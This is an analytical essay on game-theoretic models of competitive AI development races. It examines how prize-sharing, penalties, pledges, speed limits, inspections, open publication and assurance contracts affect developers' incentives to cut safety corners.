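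When the prize is close, it matters far more than the benefits along the way. Counting the prize per round of a safe race as 1:

- two safe teams get 1/2 each;
- two unsafe teams get *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each, because they finish sooner but may lose everything;
- an unsafe team gets *s*(1 − *p*) against a safe team, which gets nothing.

Two unsafe teams therefore do better than two safe ones if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the other in total against one safe team and one unsafe team. Safety earns 1/2 and unsafe development earns 3*s*(1 − *p*)/2, so safety spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

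| Risk to an unsafe team | What spreads | What earns the teams more | Effect of regulating for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Costs useful speed |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development | Safe development | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | Unnecessary |

In the middle row, greed is positive up to a risk of 67%, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67% and 78% it is a stag hunt in which imitation still leads to the worse outcome. With more than two teams, regulation helps over a wider range, because a single unsafe team is enough to win. Copying the rival's last move does not help when the prize is close, since the unsafe team wins anyway.

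When the prize is distant, the benefits along the way matter more than the prize, and the teams may be too careful. Suppose each round is worth 4, precautions reduce that by 1, and a regulator catches unsafe work 30% of the time and takes away that round's benefit. By the paper's formulas, consistently safe development can displace unsafe development once the risk exceeds 34%, but the teams would earn more by being unsafe until the risk reached 45%. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would be better in such cases.

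The argument for leaving low-risk races alone depends on two assumptions. The first is that teams care about their average earnings per round, so finishing in two-thirds of the time makes a prize worth 50% more. If they instead cared about their expected total from a single race for a nearby prize, two unsafe teams would do worse than two safe ones at any level of risk. The second is that nobody outside the race is harmed. At a risk of 20%, unsafe development is worth 20% more to the teams. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to more than two-thirds of the prize's value, the expected harm would outweigh that gain.

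### Rewards, penalties and pledges

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the model in which teams can influence each other without a government. Safe teams can slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to collaborate, and can speed up other safe teams by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

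Penalties can work even if they slow the punisher as much as the target. If a penalty is severe enough to stop both teams, a team gains nothing from unsafe development, and safety can prevail throughout the range from 33% to 78%. But efficient penalties also suppress unsafe development when the risk is low and the teams would be better off taking it.

Rewards avoid this problem but create another, because a safe team does best if it accepts rewards and gives none. If a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, teams that give rewards can displace unsafe teams at risks above 44%, compared with 78% for safe teams that give none. But safe teams that give none displace the givers, and unsafe teams then displace those safe teams.

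Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is known to be high. This makes sense if a failure mainly hurts the developer. But if a failure could be a shared catastrophe, letting a dangerous race continue is much worse than slowing a harmless one, so not knowing the risk is a reason to prefer penalties.

The same group proposed a compromise in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Teams choose whether to make a binding promise to be safe, and only those that break their promise face a penalty. The paper reports that this leads to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario it considers.

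The two-developer example shows why such an arrangement could attract signatories. Suppose a pledge takes effect only if both developers sign, and breaking it carries an expected penalty above 4. A developer that signs loses nothing if its rival refuses, and gets 5 instead of 2 if its rival signs too. If both developers preferred racing, neither would sign, so the pledge could not slow a race that was good for them, even if it harmed outsiders.

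### One limit for everyone

A common rule limits every developer's speed directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares racing with the limit that would maximise the companies' joint payoff during the takeoff:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
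| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures assume that the companies spend 5% of their computing power on safety. If they had to spend 25%, the risk would be 54% under racing and 4% under a common rule.

A share of 0.06% is larger than it sounds because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout. After 69 months there is about 2,900 times as much, so 0.06% of it is more than three times the computing power a racing company devotes to capability at the start. If the companies stopped buying chips because progress was slow, the takeoff would last much longer.

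Gan also assumes that safety research adds knowledge at the same monthly rate whether the available models are weak or strong. If researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, several years with weak ones would be less useful than the table implies. Gan's model also leaves out any danger after the takeoff ends, foreign competitors, and whatever the public loses by waiting.

If the risk under racing is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers that risk to 3.8%. The best limit is then 0.72% of computing power, which means a takeoff of about 48 months by the paper's formulas.

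A charge could achieve the same pace. Gan does not calculate one, but his formulas imply that it would have to cost a company about 2.7% of its expected payoff for every month it finished ahead of the 69-month schedule. A company that still finished in 18 months would lose about three-quarters of its payoff. Setting this charge would require a regulator to know how much the companies expect to earn, while enforcing a limit would require it to measure how they use their computing power.

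Companies that agree on a pace among themselves may also violate competition law. Gan suggests treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

### What happens if only one company slows down

If one company adopts the 0.06% limit alone, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

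The paper's formulas also give each company's expected payoff. In this table, a company's own value is 1, the prize is 3, and the payoffs account for the risk of catastrophe and the loss from waiting.

| | Company A | Each of its two rivals | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 0.48 | 0.48 | 75% |
| Only A slows down | 0.38 | 1.01 | 57% |
| All slow down | 1.59 | 1.59 | 6% |
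| Only A races | 2.24 | 0.54 | 40% |

If A alone slows down, its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 1% and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while its rivals' payoffs more than double. If all three slow down, their payoffs more than triple, but each could then gain by returning to its old speed. So a promise to keep to the common pace would not hold unless it were enforced.

A company that slows down to lead by example can't count on its rivals to follow. If it slows down slightly, its rivals do the same when the prize is more than three times a company's own value, but speed up when the prize is less than that. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value, and larger reductions in speed do make the rivals slow down.

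Cutting the number of companies from three to two would have a slightly larger effect than one company's restraint. In Gan's model, two racing companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability and face a 53% risk. This assumes that, at any given pace, two companies create as much total danger as three.

### Publishing every finding

Gan found that open publication could slow the companies to the common pace without a limit on speed. If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, they all build on the same knowledge. None can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each company's research also helps all of them finish sooner and adds to the danger they share. Each company therefore weighs the benefit of finishing sooner against the full danger its work creates, as it would under a common rule.

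In the baseline, the companies would spend an average of 0.06% of their computing power on capability, compared with 0.33% if only the contest were removed.

Delays in publication partly restore the race between companies. With Gan's numbers, a six-month head start improves a company's odds against a rival by 57%. Companies could also keep their best work private, and foreign competitors could use whatever the others published.

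Partial openness may even be worse than secrecy. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take precautions because it is ahead, so publication that narrows its lead without ending the contest would make the leader less careful. Gan's result is therefore a poor argument for simply publishing more.

### Why the White House Accord does not slow the model's race

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to set up internal teams to check that the controls work. They also agreed to use an external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

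In Gan's model, each company therefore has as much to gain from speed as before. If audits led every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing companies would use the remaining 75% for capability. The risk would still fall from 75% to 54%, so the audits could be worthwhile even though the race became faster.

The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would reduce the risk to 63% if the companies kept their old speed. But they respond by raising their research from 50% to 61% of computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%.

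Turning the four commitments into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed. Audits could slow development if a company had to wait for approval before training or releasing its next model. The accord has no such requirement, and Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

### A tax on cooperation

A common rule needs somebody to enforce it. Kapelko's matchmaker would instead rely on developers' interest in cooperating. It would tax deals between developers to pay for safety research, and they would use it because it handles the contracts and checks that make such deals expensive to arrange.

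Suppose the prize grows by 10% a year and a deal raises its value to each of two developers by 10%, or about a year's growth. With a safety learning rate of 0.2 a year and an 80% chance of safe deployment, deploying a year earlier lowers that chance by about 4 percentage points. If the shared loss is 10, this raises each developer's expected loss by 0.4, so the fee for the deal is 0.8. With a prize of 5, the deal is worth 0.5 to each developer, so each still gains 0.1 after paying half the fee.

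The scheme backfires if too much of the safety research also makes AI more capable. The matchmaker has to make deployment safe enough to close the suicide region before the prize reaches the preemption threshold, and research that leaks into capabilities brings that moment closer. Kapelko shows that the fund can win this race only if the fraction that leaks is below

τΓα / (τΓα + *L*κ).

Here τ is the number of years of safety research before deployment. A unit of money spent entirely on safety adds α to the safety learning rate, and one spent entirely on capabilities adds κ to the growth rate of the prize. Γ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the prize must still grow to reach the preemption threshold. *L*, the natural logarithm of *D*(1 − 2*S*)/(*IS*), measures how much safety is still missing.

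With a shared loss of 10, an investment cost of 1 and a follower's share of one quarter, the suicide region closes when the chance of safe deployment reaches 95%, and *L* is 3. With eight years of research and α equal to κ, the scheme can tolerate 65% leakage if the prize still has to double, but only 20% if the prize has to grow by another 10%, so the scheme has to start early.

Above the limit, arranging more deals cannot make the scheme work. Even below it, too many deals can be harmful, because safety knowledge takes time to accumulate. When there are already many deals, quadrupling their number would halve the time needed to make deployment safe but cut the time available to about a quarter.

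Kapelko would fund only projects whose results are not closely correlated with general capabilities, but accepts that no current method can eliminate leakage. The formula also assumes that the follower gets part of the prize. If the follower gets nothing, as in Tan's main case, the suicide region persists until deployment is completely safe, so the matchmaker would need a prize-sharing agreement as well. Because the fee applies only to deals, a developer with enough computing power and data of its own could race without paying it.

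## Making mutual restraint credible

Some developers would hold back if they were sure their rivals would too, so their remaining obstacle is trust. In the two-developer example with a shared loss of 20, a developer has to be at least 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. A remedy can either make the rival's restraint more certain or change the payoffs so that the developer needs less certainty.

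If prize-sharing gives the loser a quarter of the prize, racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and holding back alone is worth −2 instead of −4. Greed is then −3 and fear is 2, so a developer needs to be only 40% sure that the other will hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

Monitoring can have the same effect if developers still have time to respond. Suppose a developer that holds back has a 50% chance of noticing that a rival is racing early enough to join in, so that both get the payoff from mutual racing. The lone racer's advantage falls by half, and so does the loss of the developer that trusted it.

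| Remedy | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | −4 | 80% |
| Loser gets a quarter of the prize | 2 | 0 | −2 | 40% |
| Monitoring catches half of all races in time | 2 | 0 | −2 | 40% |
| Expected charge of 2 on racing | 2 | −2 | −4 | 40% |
| Prize share and monitoring together | 1 | 0 | −1 | 20% |

Monitoring can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if each side can respond to what it detects. With a shared loss of 10, racing alone is worth 6, mutual racing 2 and mutual restraint 5. If the rival has a one-in-four chance of detecting a race in time to race too, a side that starts racing expects 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5, the same as from mutual restraint. Restraint then becomes an equilibrium because the rival's possible response cancels the expected gain from racing.

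### How a few determined racers can start a race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that when neither side knows the other's payoffs, a small chance that a rival will race whatever happens can make a race certain. Even a 6% chance may therefore matter to a developer that needs to be only 80% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back itself.

Suppose developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Each knows its own estimate but doesn't know any particular rival's, and knows only how common each estimate is.

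| Shared loss a developer expects | Share of developers | Trust needed | Most trust it can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | Races regardless | – |
| 16 | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| 20 | 35% | 80% | 74% |
| 40 | 39% | 44% | 39% |

The developers that expect a loss of 10 always race, so nobody can be more than 94% sure that its rival will hold back. Developers that expect a loss of 16 would need to be 95% sure to hold back themselves, so they race too. The next group can then be at most 74% sure, which is also too low, so it races, and this leads the most cautious group to race as well. Everyone races, although 94% of developers would prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome.

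The fear that others will race spreads through the developers that expect a loss of 16. If they expected a loss of 20, they would need to be only 80% sure that others will hold back, so the 6% who always race would not be enough to start a race.

Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for this kind of spiral. In their model, two states decide whether to build new weapons. Building costs a state *c*, which only that state knows. A state that builds alone gains µ before this cost, and one that is alone in not building loses *d*. If a state thinks its rival will build with probability *p*, it builds when

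*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)µ + *pd*.

Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a state's cost is below *c*. An arms race is certain if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It holds, for example, when costs are spread evenly between zero and a maximum below *d*. In that case, even a tiny µ starts the race. If states with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and the spiral can stop early.

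The spiral also depends on both developers being unsure of each other. Suppose everyone knows that developer A expects a loss of 40. A will hold back if it is at least 44% sure that B will. B knows this, so it holds back too unless it is one of the 6% that always race. Restraint may therefore be possible if just one developer can prove its preferences.

### When talks help

It is hard for a state to prove its preferences because even an aggressive state wants its rival to disarm, and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talks cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, as long as very few states are determined to arm.

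Before deciding whether to build, each state in this equilibrium sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message. States that are reluctant to arm send the conciliatory one, and so do those determined to arm, who want to catch their rival unprepared. The moderately tough states send the aggressive one. What happens next depends on the pair of messages:

- After two aggressive messages, neither state builds.
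- After one of each, both build.
- After two conciliatory messages, only the states that were determined to arm build.

Moderately tough states admit to being tough because they care most about matching their rival, and sending an aggressive message lets them know exactly what the rival will do. Because moderately tough states identify themselves, two states that have exchanged conciliatory messages know that neither is moderately tough. This breaks the chain through which the few determined states frighten everybody else.

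This works only if a state gains little by arming alone. In the example above, a developer that expected a loss of 16 would get about 1.6 by sending the aggressive message and about 3.8 by sending the conciliatory one and then racing. It would therefore pose as peaceful, and the messages would reveal nothing. Baliga and Sjöström say that talks are useless in a prisoner's dilemma and that their result does not apply when striking first brings a large advantage. Friendly statements are thus weak evidence when companies are competing for most of a very large prize.

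Past arms control negotiations have had mixed results. Churchill proposed a pause in British and German warship building for 1913, but Germany rejected it. In 1935, Germany agreed to limit its navy to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler later broke the agreement. Britain could not have distinguished his offer from a sincere one by its wording. Baliga and Sjöström think the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

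### Inspections that reveal too much

If words are not enough, a state can invite inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe that states could make their arming visible if they wanted to. In their model, if inspections had no side effects, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, a cheating state would face the same response as if there were no agreement, and both sides would save the cost of arming as long as they complied.

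But inspectors also see things they did not come to check. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman found that sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

The two-developer example with a shared loss of 10 can illustrate this. Let *m* be the fraction of races that inspections catch in time. Racing alone is then worth 6 − 4*m*. Suppose that complete inspection would also teach each developer enough about its rival's methods to add *k* to its payoff from breaking the agreement, and that partial inspection would add *km*. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

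6 − 4*m* + *km* ≤ 5, or *m* ≥ 1/(4 − *k*).

If inspections leak nothing, they need to catch 25% of races. If *k* is 2, they need to catch 50%, and if it is 3, they need to catch all of them. Above 3, no amount of inspection is enough.

Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in three different settings. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but other countries could not be sure of this. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which each country could count using spies. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

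The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on what an agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while bomb-making can happen quickly at many military sites. To check for bomb-making, inspectors would have to visit places that hold other secrets.

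A limit on very large AI training runs should be easier to verify than a limit on the ideas researchers may explore, because such runs need large data centres. But the same chips can train a new model or serve existing customers, so inspectors may have to examine what the chips are computing. Rivals would learn less about a developer's work from an independent inspector who reported only whether the developer was within the limit than from a team of their own.

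### How long a race can stay secret

Inspections also have to detect racing quickly. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long a firm can race in secret before restraint stops being an equilibrium. In their model, each firm's latest technology stays hidden for a period *L*, then becomes public when the firm deploys it. Only deployed technology creates profits and danger.

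Suppose both firms have been keeping pace with safety research, which advances at speed *g*, and one begins to race at speed 1. Its rival notices only after a period *L* and then races too. By then, the first firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps for as long as both race.

The secret racer's payoff has two parts. Before discovery, its rival is still advancing slowly. After discovery, both firms race, but the secret racer's profits are higher by a factor of *e*<sup>β(1 − *g*)*L*</sup> than if they had started level, where β again measures how much a rival's progress hurts. With the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) and a constant hazard λ whenever technology is ahead of safety, the payoff per unit of initial profit is

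*B*(*L*) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − *e*<sup>−(1.5 + λ)*L*</sup> × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

The value of racing in secret rises from 1/(2 + λ), if the rival notices immediately, towards 1/(1.5 + λ), if it never notices. Keeping pace with safety is worth 0.4. The maximum lag, which Fudenberg and Koh call *L*\*, is the lag at which racing in secret is also worth 0.4.

| Hazard | Racing, if noticed immediately | Racing, if never noticed | Longest lag that permits restraint |
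|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.556 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | Any |

The lag makes no difference in the top and bottom rows. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is better than keeping pace even if the rival notices immediately, so more transparency cannot help. At 1.2, racing is worse even if the rival never notices. At hazards from 0.5 to 1, restraint holds only if the rival notices racing soon enough, and the lower the hazard, the sooner it must notice.

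The model's units of time do not correspond to months or years. For scale, a firm that raced for 0.61 units while its rival stood still would more than triple its profits. A lag of a few months that would be harmless in a slow industry could therefore be ruinous in a fast one.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator inside each company, such as the AI testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag. Competitors would have to learn what the evaluator finds about the company's speed. An evaluator that reported only to the company, or only on whether a finished model was safe, would leave *L* unchanged.

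A short lag does not create trust, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model. Monitoring may be more necessary than the model implies, because undeployed technology is harmless in the model. If an AI system could cause a disaster during training or internal use, a secret race would endanger everyone before the rival could respond.

### The threat to race again

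In the middle rows of the table, the firms keep to the pace of safety because breaking away would start a race. Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general version of this result for firms that observe each other immediately. If either firm broke away, both would race forever. Permanent restraint is an equilibrium exactly when each firm prefers it to mutual racing at every capability level they will reach.

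The proof allows for many kinds of profit function, and the two firms' profits can differ, but the hazard must never exceed (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in the example. Below that limit, racing is the best response to a rival that races, so the threat is credible. Because the comparison has to hold at every level, an agreement is vulnerable if one firm expects to prefer a race later. A company that is content to keep pace now but expects a later system to be too valuable to delay cannot credibly promise permanent restraint.

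Such a harsh threat makes false alarms damaging. In the two-developer example with a shared loss of 10, suppose there is a 10% chance that a false alarm will set off a race between two developers that are both holding back. Mutual restraint is then worth 4.7 instead of 5, and monitoring has to catch about 33% of races in time instead of 25%. A milder response, such as a temporary speed-up, would do less damage after a mistake but also punish a real cheat less.

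The threat may also be hard to believe because, after a breach, both firms might do better by making peace than by racing forever. The threat no longer deters a firm that expects its rival to forgive a breach.

### When openness makes a race worse

Faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they have stopped, and that think their rival might be a type that never stops. How they behave depends on how likely they think it is that the rival is rational:

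- With low trust, they race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate levels of trust, detecting stops somewhat sooner can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by continuing until it knows, but if both firms do this, neither stops. Detecting stops much sooner restores the equilibrium, because a firm that stops can then count on its rival to follow almost at once.

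Information about a rival's capabilities carries a different risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled states competing to introduce a powerful and dangerous military technology. They found that revealing capabilities reduces competition between states that discover they are far apart, but makes the race more dangerous when states discover they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader also takes fewer precautions when it knows that the runner-up is close.

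How hostile the rivals are also matters. Using a related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a state that is behind uses a risky technology before catching up only if it is capable and its rivals are highly hostile.

Tan expects verification to calm a race early on and destabilise it near the end. If inspections confirm that the rival cannot deploy for a long time, a player no longer has to worry about preemption and can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. In the deployment example, this raises the prize at which the player deploys from 1.25 to 3.75. But if inspections show that the rival is about to deploy, a player that is behind may rush out an unfinished system to avoid losing everything.

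In the deployment example, suppose the leader is about to deploy a system that is 80% likely to be safe. If the laggard lets this happen and gets none of the prize, its expected payoff is −2. It can instead deploy its own system first, and the table shows the lowest chance of safety at which it would do so.

| Prize | Loser gets nothing | Loser gets 40% of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 82% |
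| 10 | 45% | 76% |
| 50 | 15% | 63% |

With a prize of 50 and no sharing, the laggard would deploy a system with an 85% chance of causing a disaster. A guaranteed 40% share would make the laggard much more careful, which supports Tan's proposal to combine verification with prize-sharing. If the prize is very large, however, the laggard would still deploy a system considerably less safe than the leader's.

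Secrecy would not reliably prevent this sprint. Tan also argues that uncertainty about a rival's progress pushes players to deploy early, because each knows the other may be almost ready. Verification increases that pressure only when it shows that the rival is closer than the player had feared.

Disclosure therefore tends to calm a race when it shows what the players are doing and they still have time to respond. Revealing a large gap also helps, because the laggard then has little hope of winning by cutting corners. Disclosure is most likely to provoke a race when it reveals that two hostile rivals are close to the finish and only one of them will get anything. This favours monitoring early, reporting whether developers are keeping to the agreed pace rather than how they rank, and agreeing how to share the prize before anyone is close to winning it.

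### Promises that depend on each other

A developer that is afraid to hold back alone can promise to hold back on the condition that its rivals do too. Economists call a formal version of this an assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough parties have signed. In the two-developer example, a developer that signs is no worse off if the other refuses, because the contract never takes effect.

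The contract should take effect only if every developer capable of racing signs it, whereas an ordinary fundraising campaign can often succeed with most of the money. In the example, a single racing developer creates the full 20% chance of disaster. If the contract took effect without that developer, the others would give up the prize without becoming any safer. However, requiring every signature lets any one developer block the contract.

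The penalty for breaking the contract can be small. In the earlier table of beliefs, the spiral began with developers that expected a loss of 10 and gained 1 by racing alone. An expected penalty slightly above 1 would make even them willing to hold back if their rivals did. There would then be no determined racers to start the spiral, so mutual restraint would be an equilibrium for all four groups, although mutual racing would be one too.

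But an assurance contract needs someone to enforce it. Without enforcement, the promises are not binding, and a company can withdraw its promise before the condition is met, as OpenAI appears to have done with its pledge to step aside for a safer project.

States with no court to enforce their agreements may be able to use an exchange instead. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, presumably because each side can stop cooperating if the other cheats. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is of intermediate size. A state that is almost level may prefer to try to win, while a leader that is far ahead may see little reason to share its discoveries.

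### Sabotage as enforcement

A state could also threaten to stop a rival's race by force, for example by attacking its data centres. Fudenberg and Koh attribute this idea to Hendrycks and colleagues and to the AI Futures Project.

In the two-developer example with a shared loss of 20, suppose A sees that B has started to race. A's payoff is −4 if it does nothing and 0 if it races too. If A can use sabotage to end B's race before any harm is done and restore mutual restraint, its payoff is 5 minus whatever A loses by carrying out the sabotage, including through retaliation. A's threat of sabotage is therefore credible if that loss is below 5. Successful sabotage would also remove the risk of disaster, whereas racing too would leave it at 20%.

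Sabotage that is too easy can encourage unprovoked attacks. With a shared loss of 10, racing alone is worth 6 and mutual restraint 5, so A would gain by disabling B's programme and then racing alone if the attack reduced A's own payoff by less than 1. To support restraint, sabotage must reduce the attacker's payoff enough to discourage such an attack, but not so much that nobody would believe the threat.

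The threat to attack a rival's data centres also makes inspections harder to accept. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors might learn of targets for limited strikes. A state that tells its rival where its largest data centres are and what they are doing makes its restraint easier to verify, but also helps the rival attack them. Private companies could not legally use such a threat.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

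In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI development. In September, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support.

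Baliga and Sjöström's argument is a reason for caution about that support. A company that intended to race would also want its competitors to slow down, and could make the same statement. The letter's request was more useful for building trust, because better tools for checking compliance would help sincere companies even if others were not.

The White House Accord, which followed at the end of September, sets no speed limit for its auditors to check. Competitors can learn more from Anthropic's later decision to delay training than from a statement, because the delay sets the company back. But Anthropic also had its own reasons for the delay, so competitors cannot tell from it what the company would do if they raced ahead.

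Anthropic could make its intentions clearer by offering to extend the delay for as long as its competitors also paused and independent evaluators confirmed that they had. The offer would also test the other companies' support for a slowdown, since any that preferred mutual restraint to racing alone would have a reason to accept.

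## Testing a design before relying on it

A designer can raise the preemption threshold in the deployment example from 1.25 to the planner's 6.25 in any of three ways. The designer can give the follower 40% of the prize, charge the leader 20 after a disaster, or combine a 20% share with a charge of 10. All three remedies depend on estimates that may be wrong. To see how much an error matters, we can keep each remedy fixed, change one assumption and recalculate the threshold.

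The last three columns show the prize at which a player who expects a rival to deploy will deploy first. If that prize is below the planner's threshold, the player deploys too early.

| What turns out to be different | Planner's threshold | 40% share | Charge of 20 | 20% share and charge of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| The shared loss is 20 | 11.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
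| The chance of safe deployment is 0.7 | 10.00 | 7.14 | 10.00 | 9.52 |
| Each player thinks its rival is less safe | 6.25 | 2.78 | 5.63 | 5.10 |
| There are three players | 8.75 | 3.13 | 6.25 | 5.36 |

### Wrong estimates of the danger

If each player would really lose 20 in a disaster, the right share is 0.44 instead of 0.40. Although this difference is small, the planner would now wait for a prize of 11.25, while the players still deploy at 6.25. The two lose 4 in total by deploying at that prize. The charge of 20 is also too low and should be 40. The same gap appears if one player would lose 10 and the other 30, because the planner adds their losses. Tan leaves unequal losses to later research.

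Overestimating the damage does less harm than underestimating it. Suppose the designer sets the share at 0.44 and the shared loss turns out to be 10. At prizes between 6.25 and 11.25, each player would rather the other deployed, so both may wait. If the prize and the risk stay the same while they wait, the delay leaves them at most 0.4 worse off in total, a tenth of the harm from the opposite mistake. This supports Tan's advice to set the share on the high side, as long as nobody outside the agreement can deploy.

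A mistake about the chance of safe deployment does less harm if the developers know the true figure. If they know it is 0.7, they expect to pay the charge more often, and their threshold rises to 10, where the planner would want it. With the 40% share, it rises only to 7.14.

### Unequal beliefs

Suppose that both systems are 80% safe, but each developer thinks its rival's is only 75% safe. With a 40% share,

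leader − follower = (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.75)*V* − 1 + 0.5 = 0.18*V* − 0.5.

The 0.5 is the saviour premium, the extra reason to go first when the rival seems more dangerous. It lowers the threshold from 6.25 to 2.8. With a charge of 20, the same beliefs lower the threshold only to 5.6.

Sharing is more fragile because it works by making developers care less about who wins. Each extra point of prize adds only 0.18 to the advantage of going first, compared with 0.8 without sharing, so any other reason to go first has a much larger effect on the threshold. The problem gets worse as the shared loss grows. With a loss of 20 and a matching share of 0.44, the same five-point difference in beliefs lowers the threshold from 11.25 to zero, while with a charge of 40 the threshold falls only to 10.

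A prize-sharing agreement therefore needs a safety estimate that both sides accept, for example from an independent certifier. Without one, the agreement needs to be combined with a charge. The combined remedy in the table keeps the threshold at 5.1.

### More players

With three players, the required charge rises to 3*D*, or 30, and the losers' required total share to 0.57. A designer who keeps the charge at 20 gets a threshold of 6.25, when the planner wants 8.75. Keeping the share at 40% lowers the threshold further, to 3.13 if the two losers get 20% each. If the runner-up gets it all, a player who expects to come third will deploy at 2.08.

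The losers' share can also attract a fourth player if the agreement has no fixed list of beneficiaries. At a prize of 8.75, each loser can expect to receive 2, so a newcomer gains by joining if it can become a recognised contender for less than 2.

### Outsiders

Now suppose the remedy binds two developers but not a third. Under the charge of 20, the two would still let the outsider deploy first until the prize reached 6.25. If the outsider is sure of this, it can wait until deployment at least breaks even for it, at 3.75. The charge still delays deployment, but the outsider takes the prize.

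Under the sharing agreement, the members join the race again. A member that goes first keeps 60% of the prize, but if the outsider goes first, the member gets nothing. A member that expects the outsider to deploy will therefore go first once the prize exceeds 2.08. An outsider that foresees this will try to deploy even earlier. With the combined remedy, members hold back until the prize reaches 4.69, so the outsider can again wait until it reaches 3.75.

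None of these remedies brings the first deployment near the 8.75 that a planner acting for all three would choose. They can still help if the outsider is years behind, but only until it catches up.

### Relocation and evasion

A charge deters a developer only up to the cost of avoiding it. In the deployment example, a bond of 4 for deploying without a safety certificate has the same effect as the charge of 20. If a developer can escape the bond by spending 1, for example on moving to another country, it will treat the bond as a cost of 1. Its threshold is then (1 + 1)/0.8 = 2.5, and it stays at 2.5 even if the regulator raises the bond to 100. For the bond of 4 to have its full effect, the regulator has to make avoidance cost at least 4.

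Relocation becomes more attractive if the developer expects to deploy more than once. A move that costs 4 is no cheaper than the bond for a single deployment, but spread over four deployments it costs 1 per deployment.

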